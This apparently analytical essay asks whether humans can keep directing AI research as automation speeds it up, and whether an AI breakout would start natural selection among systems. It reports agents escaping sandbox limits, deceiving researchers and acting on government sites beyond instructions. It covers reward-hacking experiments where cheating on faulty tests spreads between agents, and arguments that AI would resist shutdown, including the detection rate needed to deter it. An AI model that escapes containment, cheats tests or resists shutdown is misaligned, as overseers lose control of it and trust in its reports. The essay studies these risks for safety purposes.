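A two-week trial might overstate the AI's ability, because it could rely on ideas that people had left behind. The trial would have to last for at least one full round, from choosing what to try to training a successor, and preferably for several, because small errors of judgement could build up from one model to the next. The final tests would also have to be new to both groups, so that agents couldn't succeed by raising their scores on familiar tests. Cutting the researchers' hours by half or three quarters instead would be cheaper, but it could miss an essential contribution that takes them very little time.

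METR's assessment contains the closest public substitute for such a trial. The team reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. If that is right, the ratio for the whole process was still well below 1 in October 2026, even though the company was moving about twice as fast as before. Researchers at Anthropic also described "signs of life" that suggested to them such contributions could come soon.

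## Whether people still direct development when research outpaces them

Even if AI learns to do the most important parts of model training by itself, an AI company's managers will keep formal direction, meaning the right to decide what the company trains, uses and releases. They have effective direction only if they also understand the research well enough, and early enough, to decide well. A manager who approves whatever the system recommends because checking it would take too long has only formal direction.

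AI companies are aware that research could outpace the people directing it. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists "finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop" as a goal. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that laboratories may need to slow down as AI automates research and monitoring becomes less reliable. In an essay quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the extreme case as models that build their own successors "without any human intervention and understanding". People would probably lose their understanding of the work first, because they can keep the power to intervene long after they have stopped following it.

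### What a review costs

Suppose a company needs 26 weeks to produce each generation of its model, and people then spend six weeks reviewing that model before it may work on the next one. The review lengthens the cycle by 23 per cent, from 26 weeks to 32. If AI cuts the technical work to two weeks, the same review makes the cycle four times as long, eight weeks instead of two.

| Technical work per generation | Cycle with a six-week review | Increase | Generations a year without review | Generations a year with review |
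|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 32 weeks | 23% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 12 weeks | 18 weeks | 50% | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 6 weeks | 12 weeks | 100% | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 300% | 26 | 6.5 |

If the work takes two weeks, people would have to finish each review in about three days to keep the added time at 23 per cent. AI could help with the tests, but the reviewers would have to trust a system much like the one they were examining. If each short cycle changed the model only slightly, they could instead review every fourth generation, but a fault could then pass through several generations before anyone looked for it.

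Reviewers may find it hardest to judge whether a higher test score reflects a real improvement. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) treats this judgement as a separate skill, which AI learns slowly because the results are hard to score. On that assumption, AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029. If AI learns the skill as fast as it learns other research judgement, the date moves to June 2027. The slower case is better for human direction, because companies would need people who understood the research to make any progress. In the faster case, companies would keep such people only if they wanted to or the law required it.

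### What people decided in 2026

People at the leading companies overruled the push for faster progress several times in 2026. In September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without help, so OpenAI gave up a likely product improvement. But cancelling a release does not by itself keep a model out of the company's own research.

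OpenAI also paused the training of its latest models that month. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to "hit pause" again. An earlier pause followed a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July.

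The September pause came after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access on the 20th. An automatic monitor raised an alarm within fifteen minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI abandoned that training run and planned a new one with more work on alignment, which means getting the model to pursue the aims its developers intend. People therefore learned of the problem quickly and could act on it, but their earlier attempt to direct the model's behaviour, by penalising this kind of escape during training, had failed.

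Other incidents took much longer to come out. Condon reports that in late September OpenAI was still reviewing several cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. According to 北京商报, Anthropic found three escapes from test environments by searching more than 141,000 records of past cybersecurity tests. The two companies affected had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. A finding that comes weeks late can still change the next model when generations are months apart, but with a two-week cycle the company would have built several successors by then.

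OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that since the pause ended on 1 October, the company has trained its frontier models without live internet access and can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is fast enough for almost any purpose, but only if someone knows the order is needed.

By contrast, no incident prompted Anthropic's decision, according to Amodei's announcement, reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He announced in November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

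### Why six weeks may buy only two or three days

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated how much this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland reports a median estimate of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

The figure is so small because Anthropic delayed only one training run. Staff and existing models can keep looking for better methods, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. The company loses only the help the new model would have given during those six weeks. For example, if the new model would have made research 6 per cent faster than the current one does, the loss is 6 per cent of 42 days, or about two and a half days.

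Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with the estimate, because releasing the next model to Anthropic's customers six weeks late may matter a good deal commercially but hardly slows the research that leads to later models.

A waiting period before a new model may work on its successors has more effect, because it applies to every generation. Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which he calls "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Anthropic will try 14 days as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to the proposal and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. During the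 wait, research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The AI Futures Project got similar results, as expected, because it used the same forecasting model.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day wait as almost worthless. If six more generations separate the start of the loop from the most dangerous kind of AI, the waits add up to only twelve weeks. That is a fair criticism if the wait is meant to gain time, but a short delay is an advantage for keeping people in the decision, because the review then holds up little research. The fourfold slowdown in the table assumes that research stops while people examine the new model. If an older, already approved model can continue the work, a company could give its reviewers two months with each new model and lose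 much less time than the table suggests. These forecasts don't address whether two months is long enough to understand the model.

### Cheating that nobody chose

Reviewers mostly see what a research system produces. If thousands of agents do the research together, the way they work can change without anyone deciding it should. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked.

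Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Agents that used a forbidden trick to pass the faulty test had cheated.

Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. What agents saw in the record afterwards made a much larger difference. The figures below come from several experiments with somewhat different set-ups:

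| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, and had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and an honest agent's warning | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

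The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw a cheat went on to cheat. So catching a fault may not stop it from spreading if other agents can still see it.

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating reached 30 per cent three rounds after the first agents had seen the planted one. In networks where honest agents posted warnings, it stayed at 12 per cent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

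Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, and the results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

In a Google DeepMind experiment, by contrast, the first cheat arose by itself. A hundred agents were working on mathematical proofs when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The platform put every accepted proof into a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. In one run, the agents "solved" the last 34 problems in 27 minutes, tbreak reports. About a quarter of the agents objected, for example by warning others or filing complaints, but they had no tools to stop the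 cheating.

### Selection, imitation or neither

The agents in Vaid's experiments did not evolve by natural selection, because every agent ran on a released model with fixed weights and cheating gave it no descendants. One could instead treat the cheating methods as what multiplies, since they differ, agents learn them from each other, and the accepted ones spread further.

But later agents inherited the methods only weakly. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 per cent compared with 32 per cent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem followed the rule. A habit that carries over so weakly between conversations can't build up over many generations.

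Imitation explains more of the results than selection does, because the same model with the same rule behaved very differently depending on what its teammates had done. But it doesn't explain all of them. Among agents working alone, with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 cheated after reading only the sentence about acceptance. Those 30 drew the same conclusion from the same words, which is neither selection nor imitation. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat both gives permission and shows how to cheat, and the data support both.

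It is harder to tell whether agents influence each other outside controlled experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that exchanged ways of cheating on a message board. They were unlikely to find the board unless they were already exploring how to cheat, so a tendency to cheat may have led them to the board, rather than the board leading them to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem by controlling what the agents saw.

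Imitation could turn into selection if a company trained its next model on work its agents had produced. The training data would include accepted cheats but leave out honest code that had failed the faulty test. The company would then be breeding AI, as Boudry and Friederich describe, but selecting for cheating. Vaid leaves open whether this would produce lasting misbehaviour, and recommends that systems mark work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests.

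### When each company decides and none gets what it wants

People may understand the research and still be unable to get the result they want, because the result also depends on what their rivals do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both rather that each spent six weeks reviewing every generation than that neither did, but each cares most about not falling behind. If a generation takes two weeks to develop, a company that skips the review produces four generations while its rival produces one. Each company therefore does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and neither gains a lead. If a generation takes 26 weeks to develop, skipping produces only 23 per cent more generations, so companies are less tempted to skip.

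In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Hendrycks expected this pressure to make companies hand decisions to AI. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the proposal. Condon reports that President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

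OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down in 2026 without waiting for the others, which shows that the dilemma does not entirely prevent companies from pausing. But the pauses were short, and each company chose its own terms. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies can restrain themselves at all, and notes that Amodei's concern did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that when Anthropic leads by example, others copy its speed as well as its precautions.

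A verifiable agreement would change the incentives, because no company would have to fall behind to be careful. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for shared limits on how far AI may exceed people. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal. Amodei puts more weight on domestic rules and considers a full stop infeasible.

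Governments could also fail to keep up. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. A regulator that had the legal power to block a model, but lacked the staff to understand it before its successor arrived, would do little to direct the industry in practice, despite its formal authority.

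### Signs that direction has become nominal

A record of approvals can't show which kind of direction people have. If managers approve 98 of 100 proposals from an AI research system, the proposals may be good, or the managers may be unable to tell. A company could find out by adding twenty proposals with serious faults that it already knows about. If the reviewers reject eighteen of them, they still direct the research, but if they approve nineteen, their other approvals mean very little. The test is limited because people can only plant faults they understand, and a system far ahead of them might make other kinds of mistakes.

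Reviewers could also write down, before a new model starts work, how they expect it to behave in untested situations. If their forecasts are no better than those of colleagues who did not take part in the review, the review has not improved their understanding of the model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposes requiring a written safety argument before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The same check would be useful there, because if AI writes these arguments and other AI checks them, a human signature shows only that the signer had the authority to approve them.

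Timing would be easier to measure. A company could compare the time it takes to discover a serious fault in a model with the time it takes to build the next generation. If discovery regularly takes longer, people are approving successors before they know what was wrong with the models that built them. It would also be a bad sign if reviews got shorter whenever a rival released a model, while the work to examine kept growing.

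## Whether a breakout would end natural selection among AI systems or start it

If people lost effective direction of AI development, one powerful AI might choose which systems to copy, or nobody might. A breakout would leave little room for natural selection if a single system came to control all the others, but it could start natural selection if many systems improved themselves and competed.

The breakout account and the selection account differ in other ways too:

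| | Breakout | Natural selection |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How capable the leading systems are | Which kinds of system are common |
| Time needed | Days to about a year | Many generations, so anything from days to centuries |
| Number of systems | One is enough | Many, with inherited differences |
| Source of dangerous aims | Flawed training, and the usefulness of survival and resources for almost any goal | The copying advantage that some aims bring |
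| Independence required | Labour independence | Independence from human direction, plus resource independence if AI goes feral |
| Early signs | Shorter rounds of development, research that continues without staff | Harmful traits that spread although nobody asked for them |
| Remedy | Slow the loop and check each system's aims | Control copying and change what it rewards |

### Where the dangerous aims come from

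Hendrycks expects harmful aims to spread because they help agents multiply. A breakout might take only a handful of generations, which is probably too few for selection to build such aims from nothing. People who fear a breakout usually rely instead on instrumental convergence, the argument that very different goals would give an AI the same reasons to protect itself and acquire resources.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro presented an early version in a ten-minute talk in 2008, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). The example was a robot that plays chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so a capable robot that cared only about chess would try to prevent this. It would also break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, put the thesis more generally: sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a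 wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. An advanced AI has a goal that it goes on pursuing over time.
2. It can achieve almost any such goal better if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and controls more resources.
3. It is capable enough to recognise this and act on it.
4. So it will tend to protect itself and its goal, and to acquire resources, unless something in the goal counts against doing so.

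None of these steps involves competition. Omohundro pointed out that evolution and markets put pressure only on weaknesses that competitors are already exploiting, but an AI that examined its own design could remove weaknesses nobody had exploited yet. Such an AI might therefore resist the first attempt to shut it down, even though none of its ancestors had survived by resisting.

Boudry rejects the first step in *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*, an essay on the website Human Progress. Animals have lasting goals because staying alive helped their ancestors reproduce in almost every situation. A chess program's goal covers only one game, or even one move, and no program resists if someone unplugs it just before checkmate. Boudry thinks developers should give every AI similarly limited goals that apply only while the system is running and that new instructions can always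 change. They could also add a rule that any resistance to shutdown cuts the system's reward to zero.

Boudry is right that intelligence alone doesn't give a system lasting goals, so the conclusion isn't inevitable. But the proposal assumes that developers can write down an AI's goals. In practice they train their models and can't be sure what goals result. OpenAI penalized escapes in training, but this did not prevent the one in September. A time limit also protects people less as tasks get longer. If a company asks an agent to run a year-long research project, a shutdown in March would prevent it from finishing, so the agent has a reason to avoid one even if it doesn't care about anything after December.

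The penalty for resisting shutdown deters an agent only if people usually detect the resistance. Suppose an agent scores 10 if it accepts shutdown now and 100 if it avoids shutdown until the work is done. If detection reduces its score to zero, resisting has the higher expected score unless people detect it at least 90 per cent of the time.

### If one system wins

An AI that controlled all the others would have good reason to prevent variation, which natural selection needs. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books until a mutation or a malicious suggestion gives it the goal of burning them. The original agent would consider few changes worse, so it would guard its goals carefully when it modified or copied itself.

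Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents would try to preserve their goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory and found that even agents with randomly chosen desires have some bias towards preserving them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that goal preservation doesn't follow from rationality, because an agent that abandons a goal no longer has that goal and so isn't failing to pursue it. That may show that the change isn't irrational once it has happened. The argument seems less convincing for an agent that foresees the change, since it still has its old goal and can see that the change will make that goal less likely to be achieved.

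If the AI did want to keep its goals, computers would make this much easier than biology does. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) notes that digital systems can compare redundant copies and correct errors, which makes significant mutations many orders of magnitude less likely than in living things. But even perfect copies will come to differ if they do different jobs and learn from them.

A dominant system would probably need many copies, partly for its own protection, and those copies would form a population. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) argues that systems will want to spread copies of themselves widely so that losing one matters less. Each copy would still usually want to preserve itself, because it could be more certain of its own commitment to the shared goal than of the other copies' commitment.

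Beren (2026) calls the resulting danger "mind cancer" in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*. Cells in an animal normally work for the whole body, but a cancer cell multiplies for itself. If one copy in a vast AI system began multiplying for itself and its descendants doubled every week, there would be over a million after twenty weeks. The system would need something like an immune system to find such copies early. Natural selection would then continue inside the winning system, but only where these defenses failed.

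It is also unclear whether one system would win. Beren observes that conquest brings an empire more soldiers and resources, which should allow further conquests, yet no empire has taken over the world. One reason is that a ruler has to rely on generals and officials, who may prefer to rule or keep the taxes themselves. An AI could send a copy of itself instead of a general, so it might hold together at a much larger scale. But Beren also expects most returns to intelligence to diminish, and rivals to specialise in countering whichever system becomes most common. In nature, this kind of response helps many species coexist.

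An intelligence explosion would make a single winner more likely, even among equally good systems. If two systems grow exponentially at the same rate, one that starts 1.5 times as large as its rival stays 1.5 times as large. But if each system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, which is one simple model of an explosion, the larger system pulls ahead. By the time it has grown 25-fold, the smaller has grown less than threefold, and the larger is 13.5 times as large. A comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a similar argument, in which an actor with more than half of all resources keeps increasing its lead over the rest. The argument assumes that the leader doesn't trade. If systems share their improvements, as Hanson expected in the debate with Yudkowsky, a small lead need not grow like this.

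### If many systems keep competing

Suppose instead that a breakout leaves two families of AI systems, or lineages, with the same number of copies running. One lineage grows by 20 per cent a month and the other by 15. After five years, the first is about 13 times larger than the second:

(1.20/1.15)^60 ≈ 13

The second lineage's share has fallen from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent, and the population's average growth rate has risen from 17.5 per cent a month to 19.6 per cent, even though neither lineage has mutated and each may have planned every detail of its own design. If the stock of chips were fixed and the first lineage kept the same relative advantage, the second would shrink to about a seventh of its original size.

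This is natural selection in the minimal sense, but it only changes how common each existing system is. The average growth rate can approach 20 per cent but never pass it, because no system grows faster than that.

Selection can also build new traits, which takes much longer. A disguise might need five separate changes, each occurring by chance in one copy in a thousand. All five would occur together in only one copy in a thousand trillion. But if each change helps a little by itself, copies with the first change become common, some of them acquire the second, and so on, until the whole disguise appears in a population far too small to be likely to produce it in one step.

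Foresight can replace this slow process, since an AI that understood disguises could make all five changes at once. That supports Boudry and Friederich's claim that self-improvement would not be blind, but only for changes within a lineage. An AI that plans its own successors doesn't plan its competitors' successors, and perhaps nobody chooses the resulting mix of systems. So foresight could make selection unnecessary for building traits while selection among competing systems continued.

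The slower lineage might respond by copying the faster one. *Can goodness compete?* (2025), a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, calls this strategy-stealing, a term from Christiano. An AI that wants to make paperclips and an AI that wants to make people happy could both spend years gathering resources as fast as possible, and differ only in how they eventually use them. In the example, the slower lineage would then also grow at 20 per cent and keep its half.

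Some aims can't be postponed, though. Suppose the second lineage grows more slowly because it spends part of its effort looking after people who are alive now, or because it refuses to lie to customers. It can catch up only by giving up this behavior, so the behavior becomes rarer whether the lineage catches up or falls behind. Carlsmith is most concerned about systems that value growth for its own sake. They gain from burning resources that any other system would want to save, and they have no reason to accept a deal to slow down.

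Hanson reached a similar conclusion about space colonies. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the colonists who stay near the frontier are those whose strategy gives the highest sustainable speed, whatever the others would have preferred, which is nearly pure sorting. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson argued that the result depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate, since biologists rely on competition being uncoordinated when they predict behaviour from selection. Reflective Disequilibrium replied that the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies out of reach, so there may be too few waves of colonisation for selection to shape much. Sorting among AI systems on Earth also needs enough growth to act on. In the first year, the faster lineage becomes only 1.7 times as large as the slower one. A short takeoff would sort strongly only if it also sped up growth,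 for example by fitting those five years of growth into six months.

Competition might also have better results. Beren argues that it often favours cooperation, because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't, and that human kindness and dislike of cheats developed this way. AI systems could find cooperation even easier, since they might read each other's internal states and remember every betrayal. But Beren adds that this works best when many agents have roughly equal power. Lineages growing at 20 and 15 per cent don't stay equal for long, and people would be much weaker than either from the start.

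In his 2004 essay "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom argued that unchecked competition could eliminate everything people value, and that controlling it would require a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a world government. This remedy increases the danger from a breakout, because nobody could restrain the system or group that held such power. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need considerable limits on competition, but warns that these could bring tyranny or stagnation. Spreading power among many AI developers makes a single winner less likely, but it also leaves more competing systems for natural selection to act on.

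### Four ways it could go

An explosion and blind selection can each occur without the other, which gives four combinations.

With neither, the next ten years might look like a faster version of 2026. AI does most of the research at the leading companies, but chips and long training runs still limit progress. Managers reject models that deceive their testers, and companies keep a register of every agent they run. This requires no independence. An army or a criminal group could still use AI to do great harm, but people would have chosen the purpose.

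An explosion could happen inside one company without blind selection. For example, a model might take over the research in January and train a successor every month. The managers approve each successor, but by December nobody on the staff can follow the work, and the managers let the latest model choose its own successors. The explosion needs only labour independence, and human direction ends afterwards as a result. If the January model had an aim that its makers never noticed, later models may have carefully preserved it, leading to a disaster without any selection among competing systems.

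Blind selection could also happen while AI hardly improves. Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a fairly capable model, and someone uses it to build an agent that makes money from fake online shops and rents servers under false names. The agent copies itself with small changes to its instructions. Most copies run out of money or lose their servers, but those that hide well and leave a backup elsewhere survive. Three years later there are hundreds of thousands of them, though the underlying model is no more intelligent than when it was released. These agents need resource independence and freedom from human direction, but not labour independence, because they do no AI research. In Hendrycks's milder version, only human direction disappears.

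The explosion and the selection would both happen if several companies automated research within a few months of each other and their systems began to compete for chips, customers and political support. Each system would plan its own improvements, and each government would protect its national champion. Systems that paused to check their successors would fall behind, so after two years most of the world's chips would run systems that don't pause. The explosion requires labour independence, while the selection requires that humans no longer direct the mix of systems. The selection may not require resource independence, since governments might go on supplying the chips. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* gives a reason to take this case seriously, because it argues that transformative AI could make selection among values within a civilisation particularly fast and strong.

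The fourth situation could turn into the second if one system defeated or absorbed the rest. Beren suspects that the world may drift towards a single winner, because that outcome would be irreversible. A breakout might therefore start natural selection and later end it.

### What early evidence could show

Either instrumental convergence or selection could lead an AI to resist shutdown, so observing resistance once would do little to show which was the cause. If instrumental convergence is the cause, resistance should increase with an AI's ability and the length of its tasks, even in a model with no history of competition. If selection is the cause, resistance should increase over generations, and only where it helps systems survive or multiply. Boudry sets a similar standard for deception, which would have to be inherited and help agents outcompete honest ones.

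Researchers could test this with two groups of agents built on the same model, one newly made and the other descended from long lines of agents that had competed for work. They would give both groups the same long task and announce a shutdown halfway through. More resistance among the descendants would suggest that selection was the cause, while equal resistance would suggest that the cause was the model's training or its reasoning about the task. They would also have to vary how dramatic the scenario was, in case the model was only continuing a story, as Boudry suspects.

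With good records, developers could measure selection more directly using Price's equation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents resist shutdown, and the next generation also has 1,000 agents. The resisters leave 150 copies, of which 140 still resist, and 40 of the other 850 copies have started to resist. The share of resisters has risen from 10 to 18 per cent. Five points of the rise come from selection, because resisters left more copies, and the other three come from changes during copying. Developers should look first at how they modify agents if nearly all of the rise came from those changes, and at what the market or the security system rewards if most of it came from selection.

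This calculation requires developers to know which agent came from which, and they would know least about agents that had already escaped. Market shares are easier to observe but are weak evidence early on. If two lineages started at the same size and grew at 20 and 15 per cent a month, the faster one would have only 55 per cent of the total after five months, and better sales work could also explain that lead.

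Clear evidence of selection would not make an explosion less likely either, because agents could be evolving on rented servers while a laboratory elsewhere automated its research.
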